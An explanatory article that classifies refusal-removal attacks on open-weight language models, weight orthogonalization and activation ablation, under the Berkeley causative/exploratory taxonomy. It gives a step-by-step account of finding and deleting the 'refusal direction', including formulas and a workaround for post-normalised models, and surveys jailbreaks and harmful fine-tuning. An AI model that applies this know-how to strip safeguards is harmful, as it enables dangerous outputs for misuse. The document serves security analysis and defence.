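# Weight orthogonalization and activation ablation in the division of attacks into causative and exploratory

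## Language models, refusal and open weights

Weight orthogonalization and activation ablation are two closely related ways of stopping a language model from refusing requests. Developers train most chat models to decline requests for things like malware or defamatory articles. Both methods take the finished model and remove one internal signal that refusal depends on, after which the model mostly answers. Neither requires a special prompt or further training, so they are hard to place in an influential taxonomy of attacks on learning systems that researchers at Berkeley published between 2006 and 2011.

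### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). It produces a reply by repeating this step. Training sets the model's weights, which are stored numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are temporary numbers that it computes while processing a particular text.

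gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an old model by now but a convenient example, because its dimensions are public. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives it 116.8 billion weights, arranged in 36 layers. Picture a ledger page with 2,880 rows, one such page for each token of the text. At the start the page holds figures that stand for the token alone. Thirty-six clerks sit in a line. Each clerk reads the page, works out an amount for every row, adds those amounts to what is already there (some are negative) and passes the page on. After the last clerk, a final step turns the figures into probabilities for the next token. The clerks are the layers, the fixed rules they follow are the weights, and the figures on the page are activations. The running page itself is the residual stream.

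In symbols, each layer makes two additions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write them as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector (the page of figures) for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The attention part, Attn, draws on the vectors of all tokens up to and including $i$, which is how information moves from one word to another. The second part, the MLP, works on one token's vector at a time. The formula omits some details, such as the rescaling of the vector before each step.

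A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of proportions across the 2,880 rows. Simple arithmetic gives the amount of any direction that a vector contains. Because the vector is built up by addition, anyone with access to it can subtract exactly that amount and leave the rest unchanged.

### How a model learns to refuse

Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text and picks up most of its knowledge. In post-training, its developers teach it to behave as an assistant, and it learns to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) lists the usual techniques as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample replies, and optimization against a reward or a set of preferences, which makes preferred replies more probable. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment. *Generalization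 Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes a model trained this way as reasoning explicitly about whether a request is safe before it answers, and declining if it judges the request dangerous. Models trained to refuse tend to associate harmless cues with refusal too, so they turn down innocent questions that resemble the harmful ones in their training.

Refusal training changes how a model responds to harmful requests much more than it changes the knowledge stored in the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals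 fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The released model had scored 0 on one set of long-form questions about biological risk because it refused to answer, but a retrained version beat the expert human baseline.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the retrained version had also practised on biology problems, and Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains on their biology tests partly to that practice. The direct edit gives clearer evidence because Arditi and colleagues never show the model harmful answers, so any harmful content an edited model writes must come from its earlier training. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites a related finding that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

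Filtering the pretraining data is a partial exception. If a model never learned a subject, it can provide little information about it even after its refusals are removed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and that the effect seems to last best when developers filter out whole scientific domains. Filtering does not always work. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were about what would be expected from its general ability.

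### What a person with the weights can do

Most people use the leading models as a hosted service, sending text to a company's computers and getting text back. The company can screen what goes in and comes out, limit the rate of requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anybody can download. The developer has none of those controls over a downloaded copy. A filter supplied with the model is a separate program, and the person who downloads it can leave it switched off.

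The more important difference for this subject is access to the model's internals. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can read every activation, overwrite activations while the model runs, and save a copy with different weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) treats changes to weights and internal states as threats to open-weight models only, because users of a closed model can reach neither. Some providers, however, let customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading examples, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have broken safeguards this way. In these cases the customer supplies only the data, and the provider's software changes the weights.

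None of this takes a large laboratory. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and its smaller version runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending models against the direct edit, assumes an attacker with full access to the weights and effectively unlimited computing time offline. That seems fair, since nobody tracks how many attempts the attacker makes.

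Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss, which Casper and colleagues put at more than three million downloads a month. According to the model card, OpenAI cannot revoke access or add protections later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

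### Fine-tuning, jailbreaks and the direct edit

Before the direct edit appeared, there were two familiar ways of getting past a refusal.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on new material. To remove refusal, an attacker typically collects harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and an optimization procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the model produces similar answers. *Fool's Gold* surveys attacks that succeed with a handful of examples, and one that works from a single prompt without an example answer. Even fine-tuning on entirely benign data can weaken refusal by accident. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

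A jailbreak works through the prompt and does not change the model's weights. The attacker may wrap the request in a science-fiction story, translate it into Zulu or Scots Gaelic, or argue for it using persuasion techniques. Attackers find some jailbreaks by automated search. One well-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, tries thousands of small changes to a string of tokens, usually gibberish to a human reader, until adding the string to a request makes the model comply. Jailbreaks threaten both hosted and open models because the attacker only needs to be able to send the model a prompt.

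An attacker can also disable refusal by editing a model's activations or weights directly, without changing the user's request. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion weights and found in each a single direction in the residual stream on which refusal depends. They located it by comparing the model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The attacker can delete that direction from the activations whenever the model runs (activation ablation) or change the weights once so that no layer writes it (weight orthogonalization). Neither method requires an optimization procedure or harmful answers to train on. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-weight model at under five dollars. The edited models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but scored a few points lower on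 TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods.

The edit has since become an ordinary tool, popularly called abliteration, and free software automates it. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a startup, also called Abliteration, that offers a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 for work such as offensive hacking. The company says it removed the model's refusals by "orthogonalization".

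Researchers do not agree on how to classify this technique. Arditi and colleagues call their method a "white-box jailbreak", meaning one that uses access to the model's internals, although it leaves the prompt untouched. Brugere and colleagues treat it as a separate threat from harmful fine-tuning, with separate defences. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), discussing how people strip identifying marks from a model's output, lists fine-tuning, weight editing and modification at inference time (while the model runs) as three different routes. Weight orthogonalization would fall under the second and activation ablation under the third.

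### Measuring whether an attack worked

The usual yardstick for all these attacks is the attack success rate: the share of harmful requests on which a judge finds that the model complied. Where the attacker gets up to $K$ tries at each of $n$ requests, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge accepts at least one of up to } K \text{ replies to request } i\big]$$

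The number of attempts matters a good deal. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts. The choice of judge can matter even more.

The simplest way to judge whether an attack worked is keyword matching, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and as a success otherwise. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy for compliance, since a reply can avoid every stock phrase and still contain nothing useful. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests, translated into little-used languages, to three models. Keyword matching scored the attack at 96.0%, but a language model that also graded how specific and convincing the answers were scored it at 2.7%. Of the 50 final replies from one of the three models, 31 merely translated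 the request back into English.

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) notes that keyword lists can also err in the other direction, misclassifying a compliant answer because it contains a refusal phrase. More elaborate judges are better but far from perfect. Mu compared six of them with human labels, and on one dataset the best still counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. Brugere and colleagues checked a keyword list against a language-model judge by hand. They found that the keyword list had counted 163 evasive non-answers from one defended model as compliance, and that the language-model judge had marked 37 plainly harmful answers from another as refusals.

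A refusal count alone can be especially misleading for the direct edit, because the edit targets refusal itself. An edit that broke the model and left it producing nonsense would also eliminate the phrase "I'm sorry", and so would look successful by a keyword count. Arditi and colleagues therefore report two scores, one for refusal phrases and one from a separate model that checks whether the reply is unsafe.

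### The question of classification

The Berkeley taxonomy divides attacks into causative ones, which influence what a system learns through control over its training data, and exploratory ones, which exploit the trained system without affecting its training. At first glance, fine-tuning on harmful examples seems causative and a jailbreak prompt seems exploratory. Weight orthogonalization edits the model directly, so it changes the model as a causative attack does but leaves the training data alone as an exploratory attack does.

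The label matters in practice if people use it to choose defences. A developer who classifies the edit as a causative attack will be inclined to guard the training data, while one who classifies it as exploratory will focus on making the finished model resist hostile input. Either could be protecting the wrong thing. Which category, if either, does the direct edit belong to, and would the defences built for that category help stop it?

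## Causative and exploratory attacks as defined between 2006 and 2011

The taxonomy grew out of work on spam filters, virus scanners and intrusion detectors (programs that watch a network for hostile traffic). By the mid-2000s, engineers were training such programs on examples as well as writing rules by hand, and some of the programs retrained regularly on newly arrived data. Anyone able to send mail to a victim could therefore try to influence what the victim's filter learned. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) set out to classify attacks on the learner itself, as distinct from intrusions into the computer it protects. The Berkeley group restated the classification several times over the next five years, with changes in wording that hardly matter for spam filters but matter a good deal for an edit to a finished model.

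### A filter with two words

Suppose a spam filter keeps a table of word scores and blocks any message whose word scores add up to 5 or more. "Watch" and "buy" each score 3, and every other word scores 0. A spammer who sells watches sends a message containing both words. It scores 6, so the filter blocks it.

In a causative attack, the spammer tries to change the table. The filter retrains every week on recent mail, so the spammer first sends a batch of harmless messages that mention watches. If these messages enter the training set marked as legitimate, retraining lowers the score of "watch" to 1. The sales message then scores 4 and gets through.

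In an exploratory attack, the spammer instead leaves the table as it is and writes "w4tch". The table has no entry for that spelling, so the message scores 3 and gets through.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of a causative attack. A spammer who wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages mean different things, but a filter that looks only at single words cannot tell them apart. If the filter learns to accept the harmless message, it will also accept the pitch.

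Real filters compute their scores from counts. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Its raw score for a word $w$ is

$$P_S(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

where $s_w$ is the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the share of the legitimate ones that do. Say there are 100 messages of each kind, and "watch" appears in 30 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.75. If 50 more messages mentioning watches enter the training set as legitimate, the score drops to 0.43. SpamBayes then smooths the scores and combines those of the most telling words into a single score for the message.

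The doubtful step in this story is that the victim must mark the spammer's preparatory messages as legitimate. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) thought it hard to trick SpamBayes users into doing that with spam. The group's experiments therefore mostly reversed the attack. Nelson and colleagues assumed that victims would label every attack message as spam, and filled the messages with ordinary words so that legitimate mail would start to look like spam. After 101 such messages were added to a training set of 10,000, the filter performed so badly that it would have been useless to most users. The attack messages were about 1% of the training messages but a much larger share of the text. At 204 attack messages, one version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set.

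### The other two axes

The Berkeley papers classify each attack on three axes, which gives at least eight classes. The axis they call influence separates causative attacks from exploratory ones.

The security violation is the kind of failure an attack causes. In an integrity attack, hostile material gets through (a false negative), as when the watch advertisement reaches the inbox. In an availability attack, the system becomes useless to its owner, usually because it blocks legitimate material (false positives). The SpamBayes experiments tested availability attacks. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner.

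Specificity is how narrow the attacker's aim is. A targeted attack concerns one message or a few, such as a competitor's bid that the attacker wants to keep from the victim. An indiscriminate attack aims to succeed on any member of a broad class. In the Berkeley taxonomy, specificity is a spectrum.

Refusal removal is fairly easy to place on both of these axes. If answering a harmful request counts as a false negative, then removing refusal is an integrity attack, and an indiscriminate one because the edit works on harmful requests in general. Neither placement depends on how the attacker removed refusal, so only the attack's influence is hard to classify.

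Applying these definitions to a chat model stretches them somewhat. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues confined their analysis to classifiers with two outputs, harmful and benign, and left other cases for future work. A chat model produces text, and "refuse" and "comply" are labels that a judge applies afterwards. But in 2006 Barreno and colleagues had defined the learner more generally, as searching for a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and had listed neural networks among the forms $f$ could take. A language model fits that definition, and the argument about influence does not seem to depend on $f$ having only two outputs.

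### Three papers, several definitions

The three main papers define the influence axis as follows.

| Paper | Causative attacks | Exploratory attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | "alter the training process through influence over the training data" | "do not alter the training process"; they rely on "other techniques, such as probing the learner or offline analysis, to discover information" |
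| Barreno and colleagues, 2010, short definition | "influence learning with control over training data" | "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training" |
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010, explanation | the attacker has "the ability to influence the training data" | the attacker "does not influence the learned classifier, but can send new instances" |
| Huang and colleagues, 2011 | the 2006 definition, then the 2010 explanation | "do not alter the training process"; they rely on methods like "probing the detector, to discover information about it or its training data"; then the 2010 explanation |

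Every version defines a causative attack by its use of training data, but the versions differ on what makes an attack exploratory. The short definitions require that the attacker not alter training, while the longer explanation, which Nelson and colleagues had already used in 2008, requires that the attacker not alter the learned classifier.

For a spammer, these conditions are equivalent, because a spammer can reach the filter only by sending mail, and mail can change the table only through training. The conditions differ when somebody can change the table another way. Suppose a dishonest technician at the mail company opens the filter's file and changes the 3 beside "watch" to a 1. The technician has not affected training, and so meets that part of the 2010 short definition of an exploratory attack, though it is open to argument whether the technician "exploits" a misclassification or creates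 one. But the technician has influenced the learned classifier, which the explanation rules out. The attack is not causative either, because the technician never touched the training data. The short definition and the explanation appear a few lines apart in the same paper, apparently as two statements of one idea, but they conflict in this case.

Barreno and colleagues did not define the 2006 phrase "offline analysis", which has no counterpart in the later definitions. It most naturally means studying the learner's data or internal state away from the live system, since they go on to discuss adversaries who work out a learner's decision boundary from such information. In 2006 the purpose of an exploratory attack is to discover information. The short 2010 definition replaces that purpose with exploiting errors, and in 2011 Huang and colleagues restore the original purpose without mentioning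 offline analysis. Someone who obtains a copy of a filter, studies it at home and never sends a message has therefore carried out an exploratory attack by the 2006 definition, but has not yet exploited anything, as the short 2010 definition requires.

In both 2010 and 2011, the Berkeley authors describe an exploratory integrity attack as evading the classifier "without direct influence over the classifier itself". Huang and colleagues describe a causative attacker as having "indirect influence" on $f$, through the training data. Neither description includes an attacker with direct influence.

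Another way to separate the two kinds of attack is by timing. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno's 2008 doctoral thesis, introduces exploratory attacks as ones that "take place post-training". This is simple to apply when training happens once, but harder with a filter that keeps learning, because the messages it sorts this week may join its training set next week. The "w4tch" message arrives after training, but if the victim marks it as spam, the next round of training could give "w4tch" a score of its own.

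Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) still use the timing test in *LLM Security*, a survey of attacks on language models. They repeat the 2010 explanation almost word for word, then sort attacks by whether they happen during or after training. Their results do not always match the original definitions. For example, they list gradient leakage as causative. In this attack, somebody reconstructs private training data from the updates that computers exchange while training a model together. This happens during training, but the attacker only has to observe the updates and need not alter any data. The survey also sets aside attacks on the model itself, such as the theft of its weights. It does not mention editing the weights, which would seem to belong in the same group.

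### The two games

The 2010 paper also states the distinction formally, as a pair of games between an attacker and a defender. The games are more precise than the definitions and specify what the attacker can and cannot do.

The exploratory game runs like this:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure $H$, which turns a set of labelled examples into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure $A_E$, which will decide what kind of data the classifier meets in use.
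3. The game then plays out with no further choices. Nature supplies a training distribution $P_T$, and the remaining steps are

$$X \sim P_T, \qquad f = H(X), \qquad P_E = A_E(X, f), \qquad E \sim P_E$$

Here $X$ is a training set drawn from $P_T$, and $f$ is the classifier that $H$ produces from it. $P_E$ is the distribution that the attacker's procedure selects after taking account of $X$ and $f$, and $E$ is a set of evaluation data drawn from it, meaning the messages that $f$ has to judge. The cost to the defender is

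$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C\big(x, f(x), y\big)$$

where $x$ is a message, $y$ is its true label, $f(x)$ is the label the classifier gives it and $C$ is the price of that outcome.

The causative game is the same as the exploratory game, except that in step 2 the attacker also chooses a procedure $A_T$, which supplies the training distribution $P_T$. Huang and colleagues later merged the two games into one with both attack procedures, and described an exploratory attack as one in which the attacker does not use $A_T$.

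The two-word filter can illustrate both games. Let $H$ be the rule that turns counts into scores, and let the cost $C$ be 1 for each spam message that gets through and 0 otherwise. The spammer has 100 watch advertisements to send. With no attack, $f$ gives 3 to each word, so all the advertisements score 6 and the cost is 0. In the exploratory game, $f$ stays the same and the spammer's $A_E$ produces 100 advertisements for a "w4tch". Each scores 3, and the cost is 100. In the causative game, $A_T$ first puts the harmless watch messages into $X$, so $H$ produces a different $f$ that gives "watch" a score of 1. $A_E$ can then send the advertisements unaltered. They score 4 each, and the cost is again 100.

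It changed because $H$ computed it from bad data. Barreno and colleagues specify what kind of object each procedure returns:

$$H:\ (\mathcal{X}\times\mathcal{Y})^N \to \Omega, \qquad\qquad A_T, A_E:\ \mathcal{X}^N \times \Omega \to \mathcal{D}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the space of possible messages, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of labels, and $N$ is the number of examples. $\Omega$ is the set of possible classifiers, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of probability distributions over labelled data. The defender's procedure returns a classifier, while both of the attacker's procedures return a distribution of data. The attacker cannot return an altered $f$ in either game, so neither game covers the technician who types over the 3.

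This limit applies however much the attacker knows. $A_E$ takes $f$ as an input, and in the least restrictive case the attacker knows both $f$ and the training set completely. That attacker can read every score in the table but can still respond only by choosing messages. Someone who downloads an open-weight language model also knows $f$ completely, and can modify it too.

An attacker's edit to the weights is hard to treat as part of $H$, because the defender chooses $H$. In the exploratory game, as Barreno and colleagues put it, "the defender controls $f$", and in the causative game the attacker gains some influence on $f$ through the data. The 2010 paper allows $H$ to be "any method of selecting a hypothesis", which seems broad enough to cover a developer who trains a model and then adjusts some of its weights by hand, but an attacker who added such a step would be making a choice that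 the game assigns to the defender.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), another Berkeley thesis, is more explicit about the rules. Nelson writes that the influence axis determines "the legal moves that each player can make". Some steps are neutral moves that neither player controls. Computing $f$ from the training set appears to be one of these, since both players have made their choices by then.

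Nelson also goes through the phases of learning and describes how somebody might attack each one:

- When the system measures its input, the attacker can craft hostile messages whose measurements look innocent.
- When it selects features (the properties it will attend to), the attacker can do the same, or can contaminate the data that guide the selection.
- Once the defender has settled on a type of model, the attacker can exploit its assumptions, for instance by supplying data that no straight line can separate to a model that relies on straight lines.
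- During training, the attacker can design examples that lead the learner to a bad classifier.
- During prediction, the attacker can search for the classifier's mistakes and use them.

All five attacks work through data. The list has no phase in which the finished classifier is stored or passed from one person to another, so it includes no attack on the classifier at that stage. Nelson's two models of what an attacker can corrupt are also limited to data. In the insertion model, the attacker adds a limited number of examples and fully controls each one. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any of the examples, but only to a limited degree. Nelson mentions possible insiders but leaves the analysis for later, and even these insiders alter benign examples, not the model itself. *A Framework for Secure Learning* (2019), a book chapter that builds on the Berkeley papers, keeps the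 same approach and uses the taxonomy to set the structure of the game.

This omission is understandable, because the group was studying filters that ran on the victim's own machines, and a remote sender of mail or network traffic had no access to the stored classifier. The causative and exploratory games cover much of what such an attacker could do.

### An attacker with "complete control"

One attacker in the 2006 paper might seem to be an exception. Barreno and colleagues analyse a simple detector that treats each network event as a point in space. It draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training points, accepts points inside the sphere and flags those outside. It then retrains repeatedly on the points it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept a particular point $G$ that is currently outside the sphere.

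The paper gives this attacker "complete control". The attacker knows the algorithm, the features it uses and its current state, and supplies every new training point. But the attacker can move the sphere only by supplying points. The best policy is to place them where the line from the centre to $G$ crosses the edge of the sphere. The detector accepts them, the average shifts towards $G$, and the attacker repeats the step from the new position.

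Barreno and colleagues work out how many points this takes. If the attacker has to move the centre by $D_R$ times the radius, where $D_R$ is more than 1, and the detector retrains $T$ times, the number of points $M^*$ satisfies

$$M^* \ \ge\ \left(\frac{T-1}{T-D_R}\right)^{T-1}$$

To move the sphere by five radii over ten rounds of retraining, the attacker needs at least 199 points. With more rounds the bound falls towards $e^{D_R-1}$, which is about 55 in this case. Honest data make the attack much harder. If the detector starts with $N$ honest points, the bound becomes

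$$M^* \ \ge\ N\left(e^{D_R}-1\right)$$

With 1,000 honest points, moving the sphere by five radii takes more than 147,000 attack points. The detector is meant as an illustration, not a realistic design, so the exact numbers matter little.

But the bounds show what "complete control" means here. They measure security by the number of points an attacker must supply, which works only if the attacker has no other way to move the sphere. An attacker who could write to the detector's memory could replace the stored centre with $G$ without supplying any points.

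## How activation ablation and weight orthogonalization remove refusal

Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model can overwrite its weights in the same way, but it is hard to know which ones to change. The detector stores its centre in one place, while a language model has billions of weights, none of them labelled "refusal". Arditi and colleagues first looked for refusal in the activations. Both of their edits follow from what they found there and need only basic linear algebra.

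### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran the model on their 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and recorded the residual stream at the end of each one, on the few formatting tokens that separate the user's request from the model's reply. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has not yet produced a word. For each layer $l$ and each of these token positions $i$, they averaged the vectors within each set and subtracted one average from the other:

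$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over the harmful prompts and $\nu$ is the average over the harmless ones. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference in means. Averaging tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to one prompt, such as its topic, and leaves what the harmful prompts have in common.

Suppose the residual stream held three numbers instead of 2,880. If their average is $(4, 5, 2)$ on harmful prompts and $(1, 1, 2)$ on harmless ones, the difference is $(3, 4, 0)$, which has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Dividing by this length gives $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

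Every combination of layer and position yields a candidate direction, and most are of little use. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on 32 further harmful prompts and 32 further harmless ones. They kept the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful requests, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and that removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless ones. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found there might represent the word "I", which begins many refusals. Removing that direction would block the word without affecting whatever makes the model refuse. The selection took about an hour for the largest models.

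None of these prompts enters a training set. The attacker uses them only to take measurements and to choose among the candidates.

The name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does. Arditi and colleagues say they do not know what it represents in the model, and that it could be something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

### Removing it from the activations

Activation ablation applies one formula to the residual stream:

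$$x' = x - \hat r \hat r^\top x$$

The term $\hat r^\top x$ is a single number, the amount of $\hat r$ that $x$ contains. To get it, multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. For $x = (2, 1, 3)$ the amount is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 3 = 2$. Subtracting $2\hat r = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$ leaves

$$x' = (0.8,\ -0.6,\ 3)$$

which contains none of $\hat r$, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$.

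Arditi and colleagues repeat the subtraction for every token, at the start of each layer and again between its attention part and its MLP, because later layers could add the direction back. The stored weights don't change, so the model refuses again if the attacker turns the subtraction off.

### Removing it from the weights

Each attention part and each MLP ends by multiplying an internal vector $t$ by a matrix $W$ and adding the result to the residual stream. Weight orthogonalization changes that matrix once:

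$$W' = W - \hat r \hat r^\top W$$

Each column of $W$ is a vector that the part can add to the stream, in an amount set by $t$. The formula removes $\hat r$ from every column, so no weighted sum of the columns can have a component along $\hat r$.

For example, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad t = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wt = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

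This $Wt$ is the vector from the previous example, and ablating it gave $(0.8, -0.6, 3)$. To edit the matrix instead, first compute $\hat r^\top W = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and

$$W't = \begin{pmatrix} 1.28 - 0.48 \\ -0.96 + 0.36 \\ 2 + 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

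The two routes agree here, and Arditi and colleagues show that they agree throughout the model. Let $x_{\text{pre}}$ be the residual stream before some part writes to it, and let $b$ be the part's bias, a fixed vector that it adds whatever its input. After the part has written, the stream is

$$x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{pre}} + Wt + b$$

Removing a direction from a sum is the same as removing it from each term, so ablation turns this into

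$$x'_{\text{post}} = \big(x_{\text{pre}} - \hat r \hat r^\top x_{\text{pre}}\big) + \big(W - \hat r \hat r^\top W\big)t + \big(b - \hat r \hat r^\top b\big)$$

If the attacker has also ablated the stream at every earlier step, $x_{\text{pre}}$ contains none of $\hat r$ and the first bracket is simply $x_{\text{pre}}$. What remains is

$$x'_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{pre}} + W't + b'$$

which is exactly what a model with edited weights and biases computes. The argument starts at the embedding, the matrix that supplies each token's first vector. If the attacker edits that too, both versions enter the first layer with the same vector. They then compute the same $t$, leave the layer with the same vector, and so on to the last layer, where they give the same probabilities (apart from rounding). The rescaling that layers apply when they read the stream makes no difference, because both versions read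 the same numbers.

Activation ablation removes the refusal direction each time a model component writes to the residual stream, while weight orthogonalization edits the weights so that no component writes that direction. Both methods produce the same output. If the two versions of the model answer every prompt alike, the learned function $f$ is the same, so a classification that separates them has to rest on where the change is stored or how long it lasts.

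### Where the equivalence breaks down

The proof holds only if every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream is edited and their outputs reach the stream unaltered. In practice, each condition sometimes fails.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, points out that some models rescale the output of each part before adding it to the stream, an arrangement called post-normalisation. The model divides the output $u$ by its root-mean-square size, $\mathrm{rms}(u)$, and multiplies each entry by its own learned gain. If all the gains were equal, the vector would only get longer or shorter. Unequal gains tilt it, and some of the deleted direction comes back. The amount that reaches the stream is

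$$\frac{(\gamma \odot \hat r)^\top u}{\mathrm{rms}(u)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the list of gains and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Take the edited output $u = (0.8, -0.6, 3)$ and gains of $(1, 2, 1)$. Then $\gamma \odot \hat r = (0.6, 1.6, 0)$, the top of the fraction is $0.48 - 0.96 = -0.48$, and $\mathrm{rms}(u)$ is about 1.83. The stream receives about $-0.26$ of a direction that the weight edit was supposed to have removed. Activation ablation does not have this problem, because it acts on the stream after the rescaling.

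Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 all use post-normalisation. The 13 models from 2024 include none of these (the Gemma models among them were first-generation), so this limit does not affect the original results.

An attacker can account for the gains by building the edit around $\gamma \odot \hat r$ instead of $\hat r$. Young tried this with one variant of the weight edit on four post-normalised models, and it lowered the share of harmful prompts they still refused by a further 3 to 20 percentage points, so the leak comes from the standard formula rather than from weight editing in general. But on Gemma-4-31B the edit also lowered the average score on five tests of ability by 21 points, and the score on one of them, a coding test, by 53.

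Young's edits also leave the embedding matrix unchanged, so any component of a token's embedding along $\hat r$ stays in the residual stream. Edits of this kind only approximate activation ablation.

### Steering as a change of bias

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the stream, and it relates to the weights somewhat differently. To suppress refusal this way, an attacker subtracts the whole difference in means at one layer:

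$$x' = x - r$$

The subtracted vector is the same for every prompt and token, so, as Arditi and colleagues note, the attacker can get the same result by subtracting $r$ once from the bias of the preceding layer's MLP. When Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", they are discussing weight matrices. What a matrix adds to the stream depends on its input, so a constant offset has to go into a bias. If a model has no bias at that point, the attacker would have to add one.

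Steering that depends on the input, such as ablation, can't be done by editing a bias. Ablation removes 2 units of $\hat r$ from a vector that contains 2, and nothing from a vector that contains none. It can be built into the weight matrices only because the amount it removes is always proportional to the amount present. Scaling the edit preserves this proportionality, and Glass and colleagues use partial versions that weaken a direction and reversed versions that strengthen it.

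If the attacker subtracts $r$ only when the stream contains more than a certain amount of it, neither a new bias nor a fixed change to the matrices will reproduce that rule exactly. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a more general correspondence between changing weights and steering activations, but this correspondence is an approximation for small changes and may fail for large ones. The exact match between weight orthogonalization and activation ablation is thus specific to deleting a direction, and an argument about classification that relies on it will not apply to every kind of steering.

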